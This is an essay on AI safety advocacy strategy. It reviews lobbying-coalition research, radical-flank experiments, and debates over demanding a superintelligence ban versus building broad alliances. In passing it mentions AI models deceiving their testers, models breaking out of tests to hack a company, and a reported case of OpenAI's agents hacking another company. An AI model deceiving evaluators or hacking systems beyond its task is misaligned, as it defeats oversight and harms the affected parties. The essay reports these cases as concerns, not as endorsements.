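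## Studies of broad and narrow coalitions in other policy fields

AI laws are too few and too recent to show which kind of coalition gets them passed. But political scientists have compared coalitions across thousands of bills and regulations in other fields, and psychologists have run experiments on how a movement's extreme wing affects support for its moderates.

### Which lobbying coalitions succeed

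Baumgartner and colleagues' *Lobbying and policy change* (2009) examined 98 issues and found that 60 percent of lobbying campaigns failed to change policy, despite the millions of dollars spent on them. A single defeat is therefore weak evidence that an AI safety group chose the wrong strategy, whether it joined a broad coalition or held out for a ban.

Simply forming a coalition doesn't seem to help much either. Dodyk (2024), in *Information collusion in lobbying coalitions*, notes that the first studies found either no link between coalitions and success or a negative one. Perhaps groups look for partners mainly when they expect to lose. Later researchers found that a coalition's success depends on who its members are and how many other lobbyists are involved.

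*When Diversity Works* (Junk 2019) compared 122 coalitions on 50 political issues in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom, measuring success by whether a coalition attained its policy preferences. It counted a coalition as diverse if it united different economic and social interests, such as business associations and charities. More diverse coalitions did significantly better than less diverse ones on salient issues, but diversity was associated with less success on issues with low salience. Junk argues that policymakers worry more about a backlash when many lobbyists are active, so they look for signs of broad support. Competition also gives a coalition's members more reason to settle their differences.

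Salience here means how much attention an issue gets from lobbyists, which can be high even when few voters care. The fight over state AI laws, for example, drew in governors, record companies, unions and two networks of super PACs, although hardly any voters named technology as the country's most important problem. That fight was highly salient on Junk's measure, so a diverse coalition should have had an advantage. In contrast, the wording of an incident-reporting rule at New York's new AI office might interest only a few company lawyers and safety specialists. A union or a parents' group would add little there, and the other coalition members would have to spend time agreeing on a position with it. The same safety group might therefore do best with a broad coalition when lobbying a legislature and a narrow one when lobbying an agency.

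In LegBranch's *How divided government affects lobbyist influence in Congress*, political scientist Geoff Lorenz of the University of Nebraska–Lincoln reports a similar advantage for diverse coalitions in the US Congress. He collected interest groups' public positions on more than 4,700 bills introduced between 2005 and 2014, then checked whether a committee took up each bill, either by marking it up (debating and amending it) or by sending it to the full chamber. Committees were more likely to take up a bill if its supporters came from many industries and causes. Larger coalitions tended to do worse than smaller ones, other things being equal. Contributions from the supporters' political action committees made no detectable difference.

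Lorenz uses the 2017 Republican tax cuts to illustrate the difference between a coalition's size and its diversity. More organizations opposed the bill than supported it, but the supporters represented a wider range of interests, and the bill became law. For AI, this suggests that a tenth AI safety group would add less to a coalition than the first group representing farmers, nurses or insurers.

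Diverse coalitions had a greater advantage under divided government, which the United States will have again from January 2027. Committee chairs have little time and prefer to spend it on bills that might pass, and an alliance of unlike groups suggests that a bill could attract votes from both parties. A frontier-safety bill would be in this position, since it would need Republican votes in the Senate and a Republican president's signature.

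Lorenz's result concerns whether bills get through committee, which is only an early step, and Congress has dropped popular technology bills much later in the process. Endorsements could also be a result of a bill's prospects rather than a cause, because groups have more reason to endorse a bill they already expect to advance. The finding about money covers contributions to candidates but not super PAC advertising, such as Leading the Future's campaign against Alex Bores, which could influence a legislator without any contribution.

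Government officials may be the most helpful allies for a coalition lobbying Congress. Mahoney and Baumgartner (2015) found that policymakers respond to the overall structure of a conflict, not to the resources of individual lobbying groups. According to Dodyk, they also found that coalitions involving government officials were likely to succeed. The coalition against the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws included many officials. Many of them joined to defend their own powers, so a bill that imposed federal duties on AI developers could not count on their support.

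#### When agencies write the rules

Much of what a law requires depends on the rules an agency writes afterwards. Nelson and Yackee (2012) studied this stage and, in Dodyk's summary, found that coalitions influenced federal agencies when their members agreed on a position and some of them could provide technical information. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, examined more than 1,500 regulations that the White House budget office had reviewed. They found that lobbying was associated with changes to a regulation during the review, and theorized that lobbying works best when different groups agree.

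*Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking* (Dwidar 2021) examines comments that organizations co-signed on nearly 350 rules proposed between 2005 and 2015. Agencies favored recommendations from coalitions with many kinds of organizations, but did not favor those from bipartisan or business-dominated coalitions. Dodyk reports that Dwidar's later papers found an advantage for partisan diversity, so it remains unclear whether bipartisanship helps coalitions influence agencies.

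AI safety groups would probably find it easier to show agreement than to provide technical information. A coalition of unions, parents and churches could agree that developers should report dangerous behavior, but none of them could tell the Commerce Department how to detect a model that is deceiving its testers. The people who know most about detecting deception work for a few AI companies. Academics, former employees and independent testing organizations know something about it too, and if Nelson and Yackee's result applies to AI, one such member could help a coalition more at the rule-writing stage than several large organizations that offer only their endorsement.

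### Why an unexpected ally is persuasive

A legislator learns very little from hearing that a union supports a bill to protect workers, because the union would support almost any such bill. Support from an employers' association is more informative because employers usually oppose these bills. Bayes' rule gives the size of the difference:

$$\frac{P(G \mid A)}{P(B \mid A)} = \frac{P(G)}{P(B)} \times \frac{P(A \mid G)}{P(A \mid B)}$$

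Here $G$ means that the bill is workable, $B$ means that it is not, and $A$ means that a particular group endorses it. The last fraction compares how often the group endorses workable bills with how often it endorses unworkable ones.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the legislator initially gives the bill a 50 percent chance of being workable. If the union endorses 90 percent of workable bills and 80 percent of unworkable ones, its endorsement raises that estimate to 53 percent. A second union that endorses bills at the same rates, judging independently, would raise it to about 56 percent. If employers endorse 30 percent of workable bills and 5 percent of unworkable ones, their endorsement alone would raise the estimate from 50 to 86 percent.

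Robin Phinney's *Strange Bedfellows* (2017), a book on coalitions in American social policy, is the best-known source of this idea. In Lorenz's summary, Phinney argues that diversity makes a coalition's message more persuasive. Dodyk describes the mechanism as a costly signal. Groups that usually disagree have to spend time and give things up to work together, which they would be unlikely to do for a policy they thought was bad. Lorenz adds that different groups have ties to different districts, so together they can get meetings with more legislators.

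*Lobbying Influence and Agenda Setting in Congress* (2013) proposes that legislators and their staff save effort by judging how credible a coalition is instead of examining its claims. The paper tests this theory on congressional staffers in a simulation of lobbying on health policy. Staffers who cannot evaluate a claim about machine learning would have even more reason to rely on a coalition's credibility when dealing with AI.

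AI companies are the obvious example of an unexpected ally for a safety bill, but their endorsements are ambiguous. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois law, which was evidence to legislators that large developers could afford to comply. Their support was weaker evidence that the law would reduce risk, because a company is more likely to endorse a weak law than a strong one. If $G$ in the formula meant "this bill greatly reduces risk", the last fraction could be below one, and the endorsement should then make a legislator more doubtful that the bill does so. A company's support is the best evidence of safety when the law would clearly burden the company and give it no advantage over its rivals.

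Political allies avoid some of this problem. If Steve Bannon backs federal action on AI, a Republican legislator learns that some of Trump's most committed supporters would not punish a vote for it. But Bannon's support isn't evidence of what advanced models can do. In social policy, an employer or a hospital can often judge a bill from experience of the problem. Nobody has experienced an AI catastrophe, so unexpected allies can speak much more credibly about an AI safety law's cost and popularity than about its benefits.

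### The costs of breadth

The first cost is bargaining. In Dodyk's mathematical model, two groups want different policies, at positions $-h/2$ and $h/2$ on a line, so $h$ is the distance between them. If the policymaker adopts policy $x$, group $i$, whose ideal is $x_i$, receives

$$1 - (x - x_i)^2$$

and if the policymaker adopts neither group's proposal, both receive nothing. Suppose that the groups agree on the midpoint. Each then receives $1 - h^2/4$ if they win. When $h$ is 1, that is three-quarters of what a group would get from its ideal policy. Ignoring the cost of lobbying and the chance that the other group wins alone, the coalition is worth joining only if it raises the chance of success by at least a third. When $h$ is 1.6, the compromise is worth 0.36, and the coalition would have to make success nearly three times as likely. When $h$ reaches 2, the compromise is worth nothing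 to either group.

A group that wants a ban on superintelligence might see almost no value in passing a bill that requires companies to publish safety plans. A group that wants audits would value the bill much more. The two groups could therefore disagree about joining the same coalition even if they agreed about its chances of success.

In Dodyk's model, a coalition can also help groups hide unfavorable evidence. When two groups lobby separately for competing proposals, each has a reason to reveal what it knows. A coalition removes that competition, and the policymaker cannot tell whether its members hid evidence or never looked for it. Groups use coalitions this way when they differ moderately and the policymaker's alternative is poor. When the alternative is good and the policymaker is hard to convince, they have to pool their evidence instead.

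Dodyk does not test this theory on data, but the conditions for hiding evidence could easily arise in AI policy. After a frightening incident, legislators might see doing nothing as a poor alternative and ask few questions before accepting a joint proposal from an AI company and a safety group. If the company's own tests had shown that audits often miss dangerous abilities, neither partner would gain by mentioning it. Legislators could protect themselves by also hearing from experts outside the coalition.

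Broad coalitions also tend to make vague demands. Members can often agree that AI should be "safe" or that companies should be "accountable", but a bill has to specify a test, a penalty and an enforcer. A vague demand is easier to sign, but it lets a politician satisfy the coalition with whichever measure is easiest. This matters more for catastrophic risk than for most subjects, because most of the harm is in the future and voters could not tell for years whether the measure had worked.

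Getting members to contribute is also difficult, because each member gains from a victory whether or not it did much of the work. Junk lists these cooperation problems, along with risks to members' reputations, among the drawbacks of working with unlike partners. But diversity does not always make these problems worse. Heaney and Leifeld, in *Contributions by Interest Groups to Lobbying Coalitions*, argue that groups may contribute more to a coalition with members from both parties if they see bipartisanship as a sign that the coalition will win.

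Finally, members can leave once they get what they wanted, or once they expect not to get it. In climate policy, large companies and environmental groups formed the US Climate Action Partnership to work out a compromise on cap-and-trade, a system of tradable permits for emissions. The House passed a cap-and-trade bill in 2009. BP, ConocoPhillips and Caterpillar left the partnership in early 2010, and the Senate never voted on the House bill. The partnership was the kind of unlikely alliance that is supposed to impress legislators, so its failure suggests that a coalition needs more than diversity to succeed.

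An AI coalition is especially vulnerable to losing members because their aims are easy to separate, as the FRONTIER Act's exemption for child-safety laws showed. Putting their aims in one bill would help keep the members together, since none could win early and leave. But a larger bill would have more opponents and might have to go through more committees.

### Radical demands and radical tactics

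A group that holds to a demand most politicians reject might still help its movement. A radical flank, meaning a faction whose demands or methods are more extreme than those of the rest of its movement, could make the moderates look reasonable by comparison or make the whole movement look unreasonable. It is hard to tell from historical cases which of these happens. For example, a faction may turn radical because the moderates are already winning attention, and the radicals would then appear to have caused the moderates' success.

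*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments on the question. In the first, 1,116 Americans read about an animal rights group. Its demands were either moderate (better conditions on factory farms and less meat) or radical (an end to all use of animals for food). Its tactics were either moderate, such as peaceful marches, or radical, such as blocking traffic and dousing delivery trucks with blood. All participants then read the same description of a second, moderate group. The table shows how the first group's demands and tactics changed average support for each group on a seven-point scale.

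| First group's choice | Support for the first group | Support for the moderate group |
|---|---|---|
| Radical instead of moderate demands | −1.93 | About 0 |
| Radical instead of moderate tactics | −0.95 | +0.24 |

The second experiment repeated the design with 1,656 people and two climate groups. The radical demand was to end all use of fossil fuels within a year, and the radical tactics included damaging companies' property and throwing stones at employees' cars. Radical tactics raised support for the moderate group from 69 to 73 on a 100-point scale and willingness to act for it from 49 to 53. Radical demands again had no significant effect on the moderate group.

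The benefit to moderates in these experiments was real but small. Simpson and colleagues attribute it to contrast. After reading about stone-throwers, people saw the moderate group as less radical, identified with it more and so supported it more. The researchers suspect that tactics matter more than demands because the public takes actions more seriously than words. They acknowledge that their method favored a contrast effect, because participants read about the two groups in quick succession. Every participant read about another group first, so the experiments compare the effect of reading about a radical group with that of reading about a moderate one. They don't show how people would respond to the moderate group alone.

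#### Later experiments

Other researchers have only partly confirmed the result.

- Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, in *The Radical Flank*, ran one experiment with 485 people in Britain and another with 455 in the United States. A radical flank increased support for moderates in the first. In the second, the gain for moderates was not statistically significant, according to Faunalytics' *The Influence Of Radical Flanks On Social Movement Support*.
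- *They're going too far*, a preprint on 1,407 Austrians, found that moderates gained from a radical flank only when they actively distanced themselves from it. They did not gain when they endorsed what the radicals had done.
- *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, a preprint on 8,001 French citizens, found no benefit to moderates. Extreme protests also reduced support for climate policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies, and the more extreme the protest, the larger the loss.

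The French result is the most worrying for activists, because Simpson and colleagues had found no harm to support for climate policy. The French study was also by far the largest. The results may differ because moderates could distance themselves from the radicals in only some of the experiments, although Simpson's moderates gained support without mentioning the radicals. Country and tactics may matter too.

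News coverage could also change the effect. Testori (2026) points out in *Do Words Matter* that earlier experiments described radical acts neutrally, whereas real coverage is often judgmental. German coverage of Last Generation, a climate group that blocked roads, focused on extremism and crime, according to the University of Hamburg's *How (radical) protest affects publics*. The same article summarizes a 2025 review by Chamberlain and Madsen, which found that radical flanks sometimes help moderates and sometimes hurt them, and are more likely to hurt them when the radicals use violence.

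#### Radical demands about AI

A ban on superintelligence is a radical demand, but a group can call for it using only moderate tactics, such as petitions and peaceful marches. The closest match in Simpson and colleagues' experiments is the groups with radical demands and moderate tactics. Compared with groups that were moderate in both respects, they raised support for a separate moderate group by 0.22 points on the seven-point scale and by less than 2 points on the 100-point scale. Differences that small could easily be chance, so the experiments give little evidence that demanding a ban will make the public like supporters of audits more.

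These studies may overstate how much support a group would lose by demanding a ban on superintelligence. Ending all use of meat or gasoline would change most participants' lives immediately, while a ban on superintelligence would not take away any product they already use. Many people might not consider the ban radical, since many agreed with something close to it in the AI Policy Institute's survey. But most respondents preferred mandatory standards to a temporary ban when they had to choose, so a group that rejected standards in favor of a ban could lose support.

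These experiments also measured public opinion of activist groups and did not test how legislators choose between bills. A legislator considering both a ban and an audit requirement might well see the audit requirement as the moderate option, even if voters who have read about neither bill make no such comparison.

If someone damaged a data center or attacked a laboratory in the name of AI safety, the industry's super PACs would have the money to tie every safety group to the attack. Simpson and colleagues expect efforts to link moderates to radicals to weaken any benefit that moderates get from a radical flank, and possibly reverse it. The Austrian experiment suggests that safety groups should publicly condemn such an attack. But the moderates in that experiment criticized a faction's tactics, so it gives no reason to think that safety groups would gain by denouncing peaceful allies with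 more ambitious demands.

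## The dispute over allies and demands among AI safety groups

The radical-flank experiments took each group's demands as given. AI safety groups still have to decide what to demand, and they disagree about which allies would help them get it. Members and commentators have proposed four main strategies, and a group can combine several.

### Four strategies

In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, published in September 2025, Anton Leicht argued that experts should keep leading AI safety work because organizing a mass movement would endanger two assets it already had, expert credibility and genuine public support. One of his reasons is that nobody yet knows which laws would reduce the risk most. A movement formed around a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, would now be stuck with an unworkable demand, because followers often see changing it as a betrayal. Road-safety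 campaigners could move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone could count the deaths, but nobody can observe a fall in the risk of extinction. Where experts need public pressure, Leicht would get it from narrow organizations that represent a particular constituency, such as the youth group Encode.

In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First and John Sherman of the AI Risk Network argue for the kind of movement that Leicht fears. Sherman cares most about extinction but thinks advocates must take "side roads" to that issue and should seek out people who worry about their children or a nearby data center. The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, proposes a similar alliance in *A Roadmap for Action*, but wants to connect AI with movements for economic populism and against "tech oligarchy".

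ControlAI, PauseAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) openly demand a halt or a ban. ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* proposes designing policies against superintelligence and the technologies that lead to it, and then asking every relevant lawmaker, official and journalist to take a position on them. MIRI's president, Nate Soares, argues in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* that people should say what they actually believe about the danger, loudly and often.

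The case for working with AI companies rests on competition between them. A company may want everyone to slow down but refuse to do so alone, because its rivals would overtake it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes employees of several companies making this point. A rule that bound every company would remove the problem, so a company and a safety group could want the same law. In *The Devil You Know*, Leicht also favors a deal with the "tech right", the technology investors and officials who distrust AI safety groups. He thinks both sides are too tempted to keep fighting in the hope of a better position later.

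### Two statements and what they left open

On October 22, 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, released its *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its signers want a ban on developing superintelligence, which a note above the text describes as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. They would lift the ban only once scientists broadly agree that developers can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and only with "strong public buy-in".

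The signers are unusually varied. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists Steve Bannon, Prince Harry, President Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, two evangelical leaders, an AI adviser to the pope, and the AI scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. The Future of Life Institute later counted almost 65,000 signatures.

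The statement does not specify who would decide whether scientists agree, how public buy-in would be measured, or what would happen to a company or country that refused to stop. Even its signers interpret it differently. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, said it was not a ban "or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, exaggerated when he said that 95 percent of Americans did not want a race to superintelligence. In the institute's own poll, 5 percent supported the current lack of regulation, but only 64 percent agreed that superintelligence should wait until scientists consider it safe.

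Dean Ball, a policy writer who has since joined OpenAI, objected to the vagueness. In an exchange that Zvi Mowshowitz describes in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Ball argued that any workable version would be much less pleasant to sign. The safety condition particularly worried him because he did not see how research could continue under it. He said he would have kept quiet if the signers had simply opposed superintelligence forever. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster and former OpenAI employee, replied that the drafters had probably included the condition to appeal to people like Ball. Tegmark answered that people could rightly demand an end to child labor before anyone had defined "child" or "labor". Ball thought child labor rules were far easier to put into practice.

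Tegmark is right that a demand can be reasonable before anyone has worked out the details, but the later bill supports Ball's point. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence to include systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. That is a much lower bar than outperforming all humans on nearly everything, and a prosecutor might argue that some existing models meet it. The bill sets penalties of up to 20 years in prison, according to OECD's *US Lawmakers Propose Ban and Criminal Penalties for Superintelligent AI Development* (2026). Many people who signed the statement might hesitate to support this bill.

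In "Pacing the Frontier", published on July 28, 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted the ability to slow down if that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

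Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, reproduces a count of 546 signers at Anthropic, 350 at OpenAI and 199 at Google, or roughly 10, 3 and 2 percent of the staff listed on LinkedIn. The signers included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. On the first day, 267 of 1,134 signers were anonymous, according to a copy of the list saved by akrolsmir (2026) in *Pacing the Frontier*. Ball also signed, although he had opposed the October statement.

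| Public statement | What the signers wanted | Support from AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | Elon Musk |
| Center for AI Safety, May 2023 | Treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority | Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind |
| Superintelligence, October 2025 | Prohibit superintelligence until it is safe and the public wants it | Individual researchers at several leading companies |
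| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | Develop the tools to slow AI development | Amodei, other senior staff, and OpenAI and Anthropic as companies |

Apart from Musk, the heads of the largest AI companies signed only the two statements that required no immediate action from them. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording of the July letter.

The July letter does not mention extinction or specify what would trigger a slowdown, how large it would be or who would order it. This let people with incompatible aims sign it. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might urgently want a coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban. A colleague who posts as viemccoy signed but promised to fight a permanent pause.

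Soares called the letter progress but went through it clause by clause, criticizing its wording as too soft. He thought most readers would take "emerging risks" to mean models that break out of a test and hack a company, while many signers meant machines that could replace humanity. He would have asked for the option to "stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". Mowshowitz preferred that wording but thought many signers would not have signed a letter that said "stop", and he defended the letter's ambiguity as deliberate.

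The signatures are strong evidence that many people who build AI are worried, but much weaker evidence about policy, because a president could satisfy the letter by funding research on how to monitor AI chips and never using the results. A reader of Mowshowitz's post doubted that the letter would work, arguing that employees have more influence over their managers than over a government that does not want to share decisions with other countries. Another reader, who sometimes speaks to policymakers, replied that such letters are useful because officials can cite them to justify acting.

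### The case for breadth

Supporters of broad alliances point out that few people worry mainly about extreme AI risk. A protest outside Anthropic's office in March 2026 drew at most a couple of hundred people. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* concludes that people focused on extreme risk need allies to build a mass movement.

ControlAI's experience suggests that a small group can still reach legislators. Miotti, Amadori and Alfour report in *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget* that ControlAI briefed 18 members of Congress in five months with about one employee in the United States. In Canada, one employee with no policy experience briefed 89 lawmakers in about half a year, and Parliament held several hearings on AI risk.

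Those meetings have not yet produced a ban, and ControlAI has sometimes asked for less than one. Its campaign statement has 110 supporters in Britain, but *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* reports that the group asked parliamentarians there to publicly support binding regulation. Many politicians who would agree to that might refuse to prohibit superintelligence.

McCoy also argues that unaccountable investors and executives are the common cause of the fear of extinction and the public's complaints about lost jobs, surveillance and data centers. This is only partly right, because a government that took over every AI company could make the executives accountable and still lose control of a model. An ally who cares about who owns AI might therefore be satisfied by a change that leaves this danger in place.

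Leicht expects such allies to take over the movement. People would join because they dislike large corporations or worry about the environment, and those causes have simpler demands than AI safety. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* finds little cohesion between striking Hollywood writers, opponents of a data center and researchers who study the long-term future. The coalition against the 2025 moratorium did hold together, but its members only had to block a proposal.

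A party could capture the movement too. Sanders is the best-known sponsor of a superintelligence ban, and Leicht expects a populist presidential campaign in 2028. If voters come to see AI safety as a cause of the left, Republican legislators will have less reason to support it. Safety groups can reduce this risk by recruiting conservatives before or alongside progressives. The Future of Life Institute has tried this. It published "pro-human" principles with conservative and progressive groups in March 2026, and Governor DeSantis told Florida agencies to work with it on harms from AI companions. Avoiding populists would not remove the risk, because a president can make an issue partisan without help from its supporters.

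McCoy's best argument is that Congress will pass AI laws whether or not safety groups take part, and that the organized groups that take part will shape them. Leicht replies that a politician can answer a general demand to regulate AI with a law that does little for safety. SB 53 suggests a way to limit this problem. Its sponsors gave labor and consumer representatives seats on a computing board, but the bill also contained duties for frontier developers. Safety groups probably gain more from an alliance when the bill already contains the clause they care about.

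#### Credibility and violence

AI safety groups have influence partly because officials think the groups understand the technology. Leicht worries that opponents would blame every safety organization for a movement's worst members. In April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server. PauseAI condemned the attack and all other violence.

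The Center for AI Safety had already parted ways with Sherman over comments he made on a podcast. Shortly after the center hired him to lead public engagement, clips spread in which he told listeners that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the companies' laboratories. Sherman said he regretted his words.

Transformer draws the opposite lesson from the attack on Altman's house, arguing that political organizing gives angry people an alternative to violence. It notes that decades of climate activism did not lead to comparable violence against oil executives. The comparison is imperfect, because climate activists mostly did not tell people that a few companies might kill everyone within years, and a single attack can't settle the question. But the man was reading about extinction before any large movement existed, so keeping the movement small would not have kept the message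 from him.

Allies who make false claims can also damage a safety group's credibility. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* criticizes AI safety advocates for answering people's worries about data centers with "well actuallys". Constantly correcting people makes it harder to win them over. But a safety group that repeats an exaggerated figure about water use will find it harder to get an agency to trust its figures on dangerous models. The group can avoid both problems by talking about the parts of the complaint it believes.

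### The case for principle

Soares thinks legislators notice when someone hides a larger concern behind a smaller one. At a dinner with an elected official, he urged the other guests to speak their minds, and the boldest concern anyone raised was that AI might help Iran produce nuclear material. The official replied that a bigger worry was superintelligence wiping out humanity, perhaps starting within three years.

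Miotti and colleagues base a similar argument on more than 300 meetings with lawmakers, most of whom had never heard anyone explain the risk of extinction. They blame experts and companies for avoiding the subject, so extinction is the only AI risk they talk about. They think that also campaigning on jobs or chatbots would lead politicians to respond with weak, unfocused laws.

But a group that believes AI threatens both jobs and human survival does not lie by starting with jobs, which most people in the message tests found more compelling. The honesty argument applies mainly to groups that privately think the smaller concern is unimportant. The audience also matters, because a legislator with an hour for a briefing can consider an argument that would fail in a thirty-second advertisement.

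Soares and a friend who helped draft SB 1047 disagree about why the bill failed. The friend thought it was slightly too controversial, and that a weaker version might have passed. Soares thought it was too timid. In his view, politicians mistook it for an attempt by large companies to keep out competitors, because nobody who expected human extinction would ask only for annual reports. He admits that the evidence fits both explanations.

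The friend's account looks better now, because Newsom later signed SB 53, a weaker bill, as the friend's theory would predict. Soares also understates how strict SB 1047 was. It would have prohibited the release of unreasonably dangerous models and imposed large penalties. His other evidence is the praise for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky. Five of about seven national security professionals they approached praised it strongly. But the members of Congress who praised it in private would not do so in public, which suggests they still saw a political risk.

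#### Does everyone have the same interest?

Miotti and colleagues argue that a ban should face less opposition than most political demands because almost nobody wants to die. They estimate a 10 percent chance of achieving an international ban with $50 million a year, and a 30 percent chance with about $500 million a year. By those figures, increasing the budget about tenfold only triples the chance of success. The estimates come from an organization that is seeking this funding.

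People can agree that extinction is bad and still disagree about whether superintelligence would cause it. Some also think a ban would let China win or delay cures for diseases. Companies and investors would lose enormous amounts of money if a ban succeeded. Leading the Future spent heavily to defeat Bores, who had co-written a law much milder than a ban. If a ban had a real chance of passing, the companies would probably spend far more.

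#### Changing what politicians consider possible

A demand that fails can still help if it makes people willing to discuss the subject. The writer Scott Alexander defended the October statement on these grounds, arguing that people can first establish that many of them share a goal and then work out a plan. Employees who would never have called for a pause in 2023 called for the ability to slow down in a 2026 letter. Earlier campaigners may deserve some credit, but the letter appeared about a week after the public learned that OpenAI's agents had hacked another company, and that news explains the change at least as well.

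Bold demands can also do lasting harm. Mowshowitz welcomed the 2023 pause letter, although he declined to sign it, and later decided he had been wrong to welcome it. He thinks opponents used it for years to mock anyone who worried about advanced AI, including people who had never wanted a pause. This suggests that a group should choose a demand it can still defend if the danger arrives later than expected. A ban on superintelligence would be easier to defend in that case than a pause at a particular model because, depending on how the law defined superintelligence, the ban would stop little until someone came close to building it.

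#### If there is little time

Many supporters of a ban expect superintelligence within a few years, so they think a series of modest laws that leads to a strong one in 2035 would come too late. Jason Wolfe, an OpenAI employee who signed the July letter, wrote that many experts thought AI could begin to improve itself explosively within two years.

A short deadline also weakens the case for a ban, which would require a treaty and cooperation from countries that distrust one another. ControlAI itself expects its campaign to take several years. If only two years remain, a law that passes next spring may be worth more than a ban that nobody can negotiate in time. Mowshowitz proposes a compromise, which is to prepare the inspections and agreements now so that governments could act quickly if they changed their minds. That is sensible provided warning signs come early enough.

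### An illustration with numbers

The choice between a strict bill and a diluted one depends on two quantities:

$$\text{Expected value} = \text{chance of passing} \times \text{safety value}$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, a strict bill has a 10 percent chance of passing and a safety value of 10, so its expected value is 1. A diluted bill with a 60 percent chance and a value of 3 has a higher expected value, 1.8. If its sponsors then give up more clauses and its value falls to 1, with the same chance of passing, its expected value drops to 0.6, which is lower than the strict bill's. At a 60 percent chance of passing, the diluted bill needs a value of about 1.7 to match the strict bill.

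Later laws can change the ranking, as in the earlier comparison of modest and strong laws, but here the diluted bill can also fail. Let $q$ again be the chance of winning the strict law later if nothing passes now, and $r$ the chance of strengthening the diluted law into the strict one if it does pass. With the diluted bill's value at 3, the totals are

$$\text{Strict first} = 1 + 9q$$

$$\text{Diluted first} = 1.8 + 4.2r + 4q$$

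The 4.2 is the 60 percent chance that the diluted bill passes, multiplied by the 7 points that strengthening it would add. The 4 comes from the 40 percent chance that the diluted bill fails, in which case the strict law would still have to be won.

| Effect of the diluted law | $q$ | $r$ | Strict first | Diluted first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No later law is possible | 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| It leaves the later chance unchanged | 20% | 20% | 2.8 | 3.4 |
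| It rules out a later strict law | 20% | 0% | 2.8 | 2.6 |

If the diluted law has no effect on later chances, starting with it is always at least as good as starting with the strict bill. If it rules out a later strict law, starting with the strict bill is better when $q$ is above 16 percent. A short deadline favors the diluted bill because a law passed after superintelligence is worthless, so both later chances shrink.

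The formula cannot settle the dispute, because the two sides would enter different safety values. Miotti and colleagues think only a ban would prevent extinction, so they might give an audit law a value close to zero, which would make it worth little even if it were certain to pass. Someone who thinks audits would catch most dangerous models could give the same law a 6.

### Company money in Public First

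Public First gives supporters of regulation a way to oppose Leading the Future, but it accepts money from people who profit from AI. Anthropic gave to Public First's nonprofit arm on condition that the money not be spent on elections, and Amodei personally gave to Public First's super PACs.

The condition keeps Anthropic's money out of campaigns. The donation may still help campaigns indirectly, because a nonprofit that receives money for research or advertising about policy can spend other donors' gifts on them. Whether this happened depends on what the other donors allowed, and little is known about most of them.

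Defenders of accepting Anthropic's money point out that a legislator who writes an AI law may face millions of dollars in attacks, as Bores did, and that most safety groups cannot afford to respond. They argue that if Anthropic's leaders sincerely want regulation, refusing their help would leave such legislators unprotected and discourage others from writing AI laws.

Critics worry that a group that depends on Anthropic for funding might support audits but stay silent about a ban, because Anthropic is competing to build the most capable models. Miotti and colleagues also cite the company's head of growth, who said that Anthropic constantly adjusts its communications to be softer. Transformer quotes the AI safety researcher Daniel Filan on the wider suspicion, saying that if the three biggest oil companies had all been founded by people worried about climate change, you might think something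 had gone wrong.

The North Carolina primary shows how company money can also divide possible allies. Public First helped Valerie Foushee defeat Nida Allam, whom Sanders had endorsed. Six months later Sanders introduced the superintelligence ban. Foushee supports AI regulation, so Public First's support for her does not show that Anthropic's allies were trying to stop a ban. But populists now have a reason to see Public First as one side in a quarrel between AI companies. Sledge describes the two networks together as the industry's attempt to act as kingmaker.

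Public First could answer much of this criticism by campaigning for a rule that Anthropic opposes. Publishing the names of its major donors would also help, though that would not show whether the network is willing to disagree with them.

### William Lawrence's campaign in Michigan

Representative-elect William Lawrence opposed data centers and called for a pause on AI, so both sides of the dispute can claim him. He co-founded the Sunrise Movement, a climate group, and won the August 2026 Democratic primary in Michigan's 7th District against two more moderate and better-funded candidates (Cama, 2026, *Sunrise co-founder, data center critic nabs big primary*). He featured data centers in several television advertisements. Common Dreams reports that 12 were operating or proposed in the district, and that he described them as imposed by unaccountable "tech billionaires".

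Lawrence was much more specific about data centers than about AI models. In Planet Detroit's candidate survey, *William Lawrence*, he supported a 12-month federal moratorium on data centers to give government time to write appropriate rules. In Michigan Public's *Michigan's 7th District Democratic primary* (2026), he named a moratorium on new data center construction as his second priority, after ending American involvement in wars.

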